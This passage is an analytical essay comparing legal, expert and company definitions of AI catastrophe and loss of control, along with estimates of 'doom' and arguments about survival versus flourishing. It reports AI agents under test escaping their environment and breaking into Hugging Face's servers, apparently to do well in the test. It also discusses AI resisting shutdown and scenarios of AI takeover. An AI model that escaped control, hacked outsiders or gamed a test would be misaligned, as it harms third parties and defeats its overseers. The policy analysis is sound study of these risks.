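Congress is considering several definitions but has not enacted any. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy estimate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. The bill's definition, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", or behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". The harm condition seems to apply only to the last item, so under a literal reading, a coding assistant that deletes a file against its user's instructions has produced a loss-of-control scenario. The department's programme would also help Congress assess whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity", according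 to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines loss of control more narrowly. In a *loss-of-control scenario*, an AI system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) Examples include a system that subverts its own shutdown mechanism or gains unauthorised access to its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Such a scenario would be a "covered incident" even if it harmed nobody. Unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage would also be a covered incident. After a covered incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to shut the system down.

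The July draft of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows California's thresholds for catastrophic risk. But its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control of such model" even if no one is injured. The draft doesn't define loss of control, so companies have to guess how serious a failure must be to count.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised that bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let officials require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". This requirement would protect human control directly and would not depend on a threshold number of deaths.

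### The definitions side by side

| Text and term | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Cause | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act: catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control | Publicly available information, lawful federal activity, harm the model did not materially contribute to |
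| FRONTIER Act, July draft: catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Nearly the same, with help on cyber weapons added | Same |
| AI Kill Switch Act: covered incident | At least 10 deaths, for unintended conduct | At least $100 million | Unintended conduct, or, with no minimum harm, resisting shutdown, concealment or loss of control | Red-teaming and other structured testing |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: loss-of-control scenario | None required | None required | Disobedience, unintended goals, subverting oversight and similar behaviour | None in the definition |
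| EU AI Act: serious incident | One death or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property or the environment | An incident or malfunction of an AI system | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | No figure | No figure | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose models | Risks not specific to those capabilities |

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage in New York or under the July draft of the FRONTIER Act. The California Assembly (2025) lists a similar exemption in its analysis of SB 53. Without such an exemption, an embarrassing chatbot error could count as a catastrophe if it reduced the company's market value by a billion dollars.

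### Why laws count deaths and dollars

A court can use hospital records to decide whether an accident injured more than 50 people. A judge deciding whether an event destroyed most of humanity's potential would have to choose a theory of what makes the future valuable and then predict that future for millions of years. Companies also need to know in advance what the law requires. A 15-day reporting deadline has to start on a particular day, and nobody could identify the day a gradual loss of influence became permanent.

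Governments already use deaths and dollars together. The official American figure is roughly $10 million for each life saved. At that rate, the Kill Switch Act's thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million are equivalent, as are the 100 deaths and $1 billion in New York's original bill. California's thresholds imply about $20 million per death. The drafters may simply have liked round numbers, but their thresholds fit easily into cost-benefit analysis.

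An AI system that could kill everyone could presumably kill the 51 people needed to meet SB 53's threshold, so the law covers extinction without using the word. Nobody could enforce the law after extinction, so it has to work beforehand. That is why much of it concerns risks, which large developers have to assess and plan for in published safety frameworks, and only part of it concerns harm that has already happened.

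The requirement of a single incident is harder to defend. If an AI system caused ten separate accidents that each killed 40 people and did little damage to property, 400 people would die, but no incident would reach the threshold. The requirement keeps the law from treating every widespread product defect as a catastrophe, but it also leaves out the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh describes.

### Cases 2, 4 and 5

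In case 2, a misaligned AI rules and humans live well on Earth. The AI has evaded its developer's control, which is one of the causes SB 53 lists. But if nobody is hurt, the case can meet the law's threshold only through property loss. An AI that seized $2 billion worth of data centres would meet it, but one that bought them legally with money it had earned might not. Under SB 53, the seizure would therefore count as the catastrophe, and humanity's permanent loss of any say over everything beyond Earth would not count at all.

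Definitions that don't require injury cover Case 2 better. It is a loss-of-control scenario under both the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Kill Switch Act, and it fits the EU Code's description exactly. SB 1047 might have covered it too, if a court had accepted that a bloodless takeover was a grave harm to public safety comparable to mass casualties.

Case 4, in which a small group uses obedient AI to rule permanently, is harder to fit under any of these definitions. The AI is doing what its operators intend, so under the Kill Switch Act nobody has lost control of it. Even a bloody coup could fall outside SB 53. If the plotters closely supervised robot soldiers that killed thousands of people with ordinary weapons, the killing would have meaningful human oversight and would match none of the listed causes. A system with a hidden loyalty to its company's chief executive might count as evading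 its developer's control, but only if a court treated the company, not the chief executive, as the developer.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover case 4, because permanent rule by a few people would harm fundamental rights and society as a whole. But concentration of power is not one of the four risks that the Code requires companies to always assess, and the Act exempts systems used only by the military. Laws against treason, murder and election fraud would also apply to the plotters, and may be the right laws for this case. But they can be enforced only if the plotters have not yet replaced the police and courts.

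No definition covers case 5, in which the world permanently bans advanced AI and stagnates. That is reasonable for a safety law, since a product that nobody builds cannot cause an incident. A law can still take the lost benefits into account, however. Under the July draft of the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This expected-value test is lopsided because benefits of any kind can count in favour of a model, while catastrophic risk includes only deaths, injuries and property damage. Disempowerment that caused none of these harms would not count against the model.

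### Loss of control in expert reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". This definition is much stricter than the legal ones. It excludes, for example, a system that ignores its instructions for an hour until an engineer unplugs it.

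Engineers in other fields often use "loss of control" for something temporary. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in car safety that a vehicle has turned away from the driver's intended path. Definitions for AI also differ in how capable the system must be. Some require superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

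*The Loss of Control Playbook* deals with this by dividing loss of control into three grades, according to how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop:

| Grade | Harm | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Yes, fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | As severe as possible, such as human extinction | No, it is permanent |

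Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at the level of economic damage that American security agencies already use to classify an event as nationally significant. Loss of control is strict rather than bounded when it is permanent and reaches the most extreme severity. Stix and colleagues say that neither boundary is exact. They derived the grades partly by plotting 12 scenarios from earlier research, using economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence.

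That stand-in works well for a cyberattack on a power grid but badly for case 2. The harm in case 2 can't be bounded, because the AI's rule is permanent. But it doesn't look as severe as possible either, because people are healthy and the economy may be booming. The playbook deliberately sets disempowerment aside, but it is still odd that its scale of loss of control has no clear place for a future in which people have permanently lost control. Case 2 is easy to classify under the International AI Safety Report's definition.

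### How AI companies define the worst harm

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Their definitions of the worst harm set much higher numerical thresholds than the laws do, or give no numbers.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its top capability level, *Critical*, is for models that could create unprecedented ways of causing such harm. The level below, *High*, is for models that could make existing ways more dangerous. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used almost the same figures for "catastrophic risk" but also required that the AI model directly cause the devastation.

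Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by what a model can do, without giving a death toll. The 2025 version of its framework included abilities that a model could use to "undermine human control" (quoted by Stix and colleagues). Meta's 2025 framework came closest to the philosophers' definitions because it defined "catastrophic outcomes" as large, devastating and potentially irreversible harms to humanity. But it covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so the irreversible harms it referred to did not include an AI takeover.

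OpenAI's figures describe the harm that its strongest precautions are meant to prevent, while SB 53's set the minimum harm that the state treats as catastrophic. The gap is large even given these different purposes. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for deaths and at least 200 times for financial damage. A company that planned only for its own worst case could overlook an accident that killed 500 people, which is one reason for SB 53 to require large developers to plan for catastrophic risk as the state defines it.

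SB 53 also lets large developers change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute recently warned that many companies were quietly walking back safety commitments, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Pho reports for Mission Local that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to gain an advantage in the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries.

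| Definition | Does the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| SB 53: critical safety incident | No, according to a state official |
| FRONTIER Act, July draft: critical safety incident | Probably, as a loss of control without injury |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: loss-of-control scenario | Yes, because the agents acted beyond their intended scope |
| AI Kill Switch Act: loss-of-control scenario | Unclear, because it began in a test |
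| EU AI Act: serious incident | Unclear |
| International AI Safety Report: loss of control | No, because people regained control |
| Loss of Control Playbook | Deviation, unless the damage was nationally significant |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework: severe harm | No |

The incident was not reportable under California's SB 53, even though the agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, which are two of the causes on the law's list. The harm was far too small, and loss of control is reportable only if someone dies or is hurt. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency services office, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because its definition of a safety incident included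 a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

The Kill Switch Act does not require injuries, but it excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, and OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of a test. The better reading is that the exclusion covers only what happens inside the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a *controlled* environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The drafters may not have had this case in mind, since the text is dated 13 July and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported on 23 July that OpenAI had disclosed the incident only days earlier.

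The bill's reference to an unintended *goal* also creates a difficulty. If the agents were trying to do well in the test, OpenAI had intended their goal and only their method was unintended. A court might still find a loss-of-control scenario, since the bill's examples include altering safety restrictions without permission. But a definition based on goals can lead to disputes about what an AI system was trying to do, which is harder to establish than whether it entered a server without permission.

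The EU AI Act has a similar gap. It exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The drafters do not seem to have anticipated the question of whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when the agents escape from it. Even if the exemption did not apply, regulators would have to decide whether the harm to Hugging Face's property was serious.

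A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The simplest improvement would be to make any escape from a developer's control reportable if it affects outsiders, even if no one is hurt. Lawmakers could keep the threshold of 50 people for catastrophic risk. Aviation authorities already investigate near misses as well as crashes, so that they can learn from less serious mistakes before enough people have died to meet a threshold.

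## What people mean when they estimate the chance of "doom"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew over 110 million views within days. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Their colleague Samuel Marks added that AI developers think their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three posts.

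Reports of Hubinger's estimate soon changed or dropped its deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his "within the next decade" but then gives the deadline as 2030. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, has no deadline. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% falls before the end of 2030, so moving the deadline to 2030 without changing the percentage more than doubles the yearly risk. Hubinger's own figure for 2030 might be lower than 4%, since he called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online.

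Reporters also grouped his figure with estimates of different outcomes. Axios said that influential people had held the same position for years. It cited Hinton's 10–20% for extinction alone alongside a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that billions of people survive.

Benthall (2026) asks which outcomes Marks thinks are similarly bad in the phrase *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. Permanent disempowerment and astronomical suffering are obvious candidates, but Marks named neither. Benthall also finds "AI" too vague as a cause. For example, the probability that someone uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone depends largely on facts about viruses and public health, which AI researchers have no special knowledge of.

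In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport tries to supply the missing cause, and thinks Hubinger meant agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safety checks. That reading is probably too narrow, because Hubinger also said in the post that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) raises a complaint about forecasting in general. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often make predictions too vague to check, such as that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis. His remedy was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Hubinger's forecast defines the event ("all humans") and the deadline ("the next decade") fairly clearly, but if he turned out to be right, nobody would be left to check.

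### One person, three numbers

In 2023 Christiano published separate estimates for several versions of the question. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in the same period. He attributed 11 of the 20 percentage points for mass death to takeover. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction, assuming that every takeover counts as a ruined future.

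| | Most people die | Most people survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Ruined without a takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| **Total** | **20%** | **26%** | **46%** |

So in more than half of the futures Christiano considered ruined, most people were still alive, and more than half involved no AI takeover. He defined "most" as over 50%, so the 20% is an upper limit on his chance of extinction within those ten years. Yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his 46% among estimates of extinction risk, directly after a survey average of 14.4% for a question that also covered severe disempowerment. It warns afterwards that people define "doom" differently.

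Other people's estimates give extinction a different share of doom. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. At least three-quarters of Buterin's doom is therefore extinction within a few decades, compared with at most 43% of Christiano's. MacAskill gives humanity a more than 80% chance of surviving this century but expects the survivors to achieve less than a tenth of what they could. His p(doom) is therefore below 20% if doom means not surviving, but if it means missing most of the best feasible future, he expects something like doom even when humanity survives.

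Christiano warned people to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days.

Christiano's statements in September 2026 are hard to compare with his 2023 figures. He saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, which gives a rough date but no percentage. The 2023 figures had no calendar date, because they ran from whenever powerful AI arrived. His warning on joining OpenAI's board also depends on companies building superintelligence without more robust alignment, a condition that the 22% did not have. He clearly thinks the danger is close, but these statements don't show whether he thinks it is larger than he did in 2023.

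### From takeover to deaths

An estimate of the chance of an AI takeover leaves open how many people would die in one. In 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and about 50% of the people then alive would die on average.

Most of the extinction risk comes from industry. AI systems expanding as fast as they could might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart, and would kill everyone in the process unless they had some reason not to. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and cost well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach. Even a very slight concern for humans could therefore be enough. Greenblatt thinks such a concern is about 85% likely to exist, and about 80% likely to be sufficient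 if it does, which makes

0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 70%.

A chance of stronger concern, and of AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, brings the risk of extinction from industry down to about 15%. He adds 4 points for AI systems that actively want to kill or transform people, and about 5 for the violence of the takeover itself. In the remaining 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

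0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%.

In 2026, one AI safety researcher put the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at 35%. Combined with Greenblatt's figures, that gives a chance of extinction of 0.35 × 25%, or about 9%, and an expected share of people killed of 0.35 × 50%, or 17.5%. With a world population of 8.3 billion, that is almost 1.5 billion expected deaths. A newspaper could therefore report the same view of the future as a p(doom) of 35%, 17.5% or 9%.

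Greenblatt counts extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years, so the 9% isn't the chance of extinction within ten years. He counts as dead anyone whom an AI has rewired into a completely different person against their will, but not people who willingly upload themselves.

The same calculation can be done in reverse. Assuming AI could kill everyone only by taking over, Hubinger's 10% for extinction would imply a chance of takeover above 40% if he accepted Greenblatt's 25%, but only slightly above 10% if he thought a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. His post is compatible with both, though they are very different opinions about how likely companies are to lose control.

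### All or almost nobody

Levin, another writer on AI risk, expects superintelligence to kill either nearly everyone or a very small share of people. Levin's estimates are a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of humanity, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%.

The best argument for this is that people would fight back. Faced with boiling oceans, they would resist desperately, and an AI that had been indifferent to them would then have a reason to wipe them out. Levin adds that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Levin also compares takeovers to plane crashes, because about half of fatal crashes kill everybody on board and few kill around half the people.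 This comparison shows that middling death tolls can be rare, but it is weaker because they are rare in plane crashes due to the forces on a human body, and nothing similar need apply to a takeover.

Levin puts expected deaths at about 89% given takeover, against Greenblatt's 50%. Part of that gap may come from the definition. The 89% is what one gets by counting only the deadlier outcomes as takeovers, and taking half as the average toll in the middle group:

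(29 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%.

A takeover that killed almost nobody would be missing from this sum. Greenblatt's average includes bloodless takeovers, and they pull it down.

People who expect everyone to die reject the idea that AI would care about humans even slightly. One reader of Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that it would at 10–15% at most, and argues that if alignment work had succeeded well enough to make an AI care about people in the right way, there would probably have been no takeover. Training might instead leave the AI with a distorted form of care, such as running crude simulated humans who praise it all day. Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, partly because the AI might also spare people to please someone else, such as aliens it expected to trade with.

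The objection about alignment is a good argument against hoping that the AI would treat people *well*. It is less convincing as an argument against survival, because keeping people alive would take so few of the AI's resources. But nobody has evidence about how a superintelligence would weigh a very minor wish that is very easy to satisfy, and Greenblatt himself notes that human organisations rarely act on such wishes.

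### How survey questions change the answer

The most widely quoted figure from AI researchers comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The respondents were 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Three of the questions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw only one of them, chosen at random. Almost everyone also answered a broader question about the effects of machines that outperform humans at every task.

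| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way for AI advances to destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, and AI Impacts had found the same thing with a smaller group in 2022. A plausible explanation is that mentioning loss of control reminds people of a way the disaster could happen. The medians may exaggerate the difference because people favour round numbers like 5% and 10%, and the means are much closer.

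Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The criticism is fair, but if he is worried about exaggeration, specifying a mechanism might not lower the estimates, since the question that came closest to naming one got the highest answers.

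News headlines reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the questions covered disempowerment because her team cared about anything that would effectively end humanity. She concedes that it's unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes.

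The format of the answer may matter even more than the wording. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower when they were shown the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents gave mistakenly high answers for this reason. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% would presumably round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%.

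Estimates also depend on who answers, and people who attend a debate on AI risk are hardly typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before one such debate at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a slightly altered version of the first question was in the 40–60% range.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 avoided some of these problems by asking about extinction and catastrophe separately. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before then. For superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, the medians were 0.38% and 2.13%. The experts' estimates were about six to eight times higher, but both groups thought a catastrophe at least four times as likely as extinction, which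 a single question about "doom" would not have shown.

### When researchers choose their own worries

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers for their biggest worry instead of a probability. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use, misinformation, jobs and several other concerns.

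This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about something that is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam's full table in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), concentration of power (3.9%) and disempowerment (1.0%) as separate categories. It gives "rogue AI taking over" as an example of existential risk, but not the "eventual disempowerment of humans". Someone using Bostrom's definition might combine all four and get as much as 12%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one category.

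O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied their concerns are. They have a point, but an open question doesn't show how seriously people take the dangers they didn't put first. The team also collected the answers in June and July 2024, which is a long time ago for such a fast-moving subject.

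### What safety leaders mean by disempowerment

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The respondents had chosen to work on such risks, and one critic complained that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views.

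The comments show that respondents were estimating different things. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if "humans as they exist today aren't around". Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control *and* few or none of its values survived, so deliberately empowering a successor species wouldn't qualify. A respondent who put extinction below 10% thought disempowerment was significantly likely but not necessarily bad. Another wondered how much control most people have over their lives now.

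Test case 3, in which humans willingly give way to digital descendants, is an extinction on the plain meaning of the words and would count towards the 25%, but several of these respondents would apparently have left it out. The question also doesn't mention AI, so the answers include the risk from nuclear war and pandemics.

An online poll asked people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, for the mildest scenario they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment. The sample is far too small to establish what the wider community thinks, but the poll author's own estimates show how much the definition matters. Given AGI, the author put the chance of mass death at 15% and the chance of disempowerment *without* mass death at 60%. Those estimates imply a p(doom) of about 15% under the majority's definition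 and 75% under the author's, which includes disempowerment.

### What a usable estimate states

An estimate needs to specify an outcome, a cause, a date and the conditions it assumes. Of these, people most often leave out the conditions. Christiano gave a 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems built by humans, but said it would be about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent one. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, since companies would take some precautions just to sell a working product. Two people who give estimates of 15% and 50% may therefore agree about the technology and differ only in whether they have allowed for attempts to make it safe.

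The earlier example might read in full: "There is a 9% chance that misaligned AI seizes power by the end of 2036 and that every human is dead within 300 years as a result, assuming that companies and governments make about as much effort to prevent it as I now expect." This is too long for a headline, but it is specific enough for another forecaster to identify exactly where they disagree.

Forecasters can also ask about smaller disasters to find out within a few years whether their methods work. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms from AI ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage up to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems estimate that the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people is less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Accurate forecasts of the smaller harms would be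 some reason to trust the forecasts of larger ones, but only a weak one if a takeover could happen without smaller disasters first. Counting deaths and financial damage would also miss a bloodless takeover, so anyone who considers that a form of doom needs a separate question about it.

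## How the choice of definition changes priorities

A forecaster can ask about a bloodless takeover separately, but anyone deciding how to use their money or career has to compare it with plagues, wars and coups. For this comparison, Bostrom proposes a rule called Maxipok, under which people trying to do the most good, impartially, should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

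Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, so it gives no reason to turn a decent future into a better one. That makes sense only if nearly every likely future is either close to worthless or close to the best. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption *Dichotomy* and argue against it. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less useful when they vary continuously.

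### A strong world government

MacAskill and Assadi split an action's effect into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript b stands for the baseline, in which nobody acts, and x for the action. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the change in expected value is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

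The part before the plus sign is the *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is the *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Maxipok includes only existential impact.

In their example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a future without the government and without a catastrophe is worth 1, the effect of creating the government is

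(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Choosing the government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, but maxipok still recommends it because a permanent loss of 5% is far too small to be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition.

The government would be worth creating if the extinction risk were above 5%. The example also covers only one century. If the same 1% risk returned every century and the government removed it each time, the total risk prevented would pass 5% in the sixth century, and creating the government would be the better choice. The example is therefore a poor argument against world government, but it shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so its defenders can accept exceptions as long as they are rare.

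### Are futures nearly all or nothing?

Exceptions would be rare if Dichotomy were true. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, which captures objects that come close enough to a planet while others escape. If any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value went on to achieve 90%, few futures would end up in between. But some people would not want to be drawn towards the best path. For example, a dictator who suspected that moral arguments might persuade him could arrange never to hear them.

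Dichotomy would also hold if value had a low ceiling that most surviving civilisations could reach. Besides the problems shown by the case of common-sense utopia, such a ceiling could imply that survival itself is bad. MacAskill and Assadi find it very implausible that badness has a limit, since ten times as many tortured beings seems about ten times as bad. Suppose one happy solar system comes close to the maximum possible good, while suffering can keep adding up across 10^22 star systems. Then a chance of slightly more than one in 10^22 that someone fills them all with misery would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which conflicts with Maxipok.

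The best use of resources may also be vastly better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever this use would produce *valorium*. If other likely uses produce less than a thousandth as much value, a future without valorium is nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence is thin and mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences may be far better than the rest. But the perceived brightness of a light grows much more slowly than its physical intensity, and pleasure may work similarly.

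Even if valorium exists, different groups might divide up space. If the groups that want valorium settle 30% of it, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible future, and a small change in their share slightly changes that value. This is a good reason to reject Dichotomy, though the argument is strongest when there are a few large groups. With thousands of small ones, the differences might average out, so that most surviving futures would be about equally good and survival would again matter most.

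### Survival times flourishing

In MacAskill's simpler model for comparing the two kinds of work, the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. S (surviving) is the probability that no event this century locks in a future with almost no value. F (flourishing) is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. With the earlier figures of 80% for S and 10% for F, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible value.

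Adding one percentage point to S raises the product of S and F from 0.08 to 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081. Adding one point to F instead raises it to 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain eight times as large. In a passage quoted in *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill adds that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

A point of F may be much harder to gain than a point of S, so MacAskill prefers to compare equal proportional progress on each problem. Removing 1% of the shortfall in S raises it from 80% to 80.2%, and removing 1% of the shortfall in F raises it from 10% to 10.9%. The second gain is 36 times as large. The table shows how both ratios change with S and F. MacAskill supplies all the figures except those in the last row, which is for someone pessimistic about survival but hopeful about what survivors would achieve.

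| S | F | Gain from one point of F ÷ gain from one point of S | Gain from closing 1% of the gap in F ÷ same for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Both ratios are above 1 whenever S is larger than F. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, says that the argument fails for people with a very high p(doom). The threshold depends on F. If F is 10%, for example, flourishing remains the larger problem until existential risk reaches 90%. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, objected that survival is far from its ceiling. That may be true, but the argument requires only that F is further from its ceiling than S is.

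Work on survival is also worth less if catastrophe is more likely in worlds that would be badly run anyway. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. Expected F is then 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so expected F falls to 1.9% and saving that world is worth about a fifth as much as the 10% average would imply.

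One reader replied that danger and flourishing may share a cause, because competition between companies and between countries has produced much of humanity's progress as well as the race to build AI. MacAskill agrees that competition has had this effect but doubts that the past is much evidence about a world with AGI. Both the discount and the reply rely on a guess about what a narrowly saved world would be like.

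### Moving the line for a worthless future

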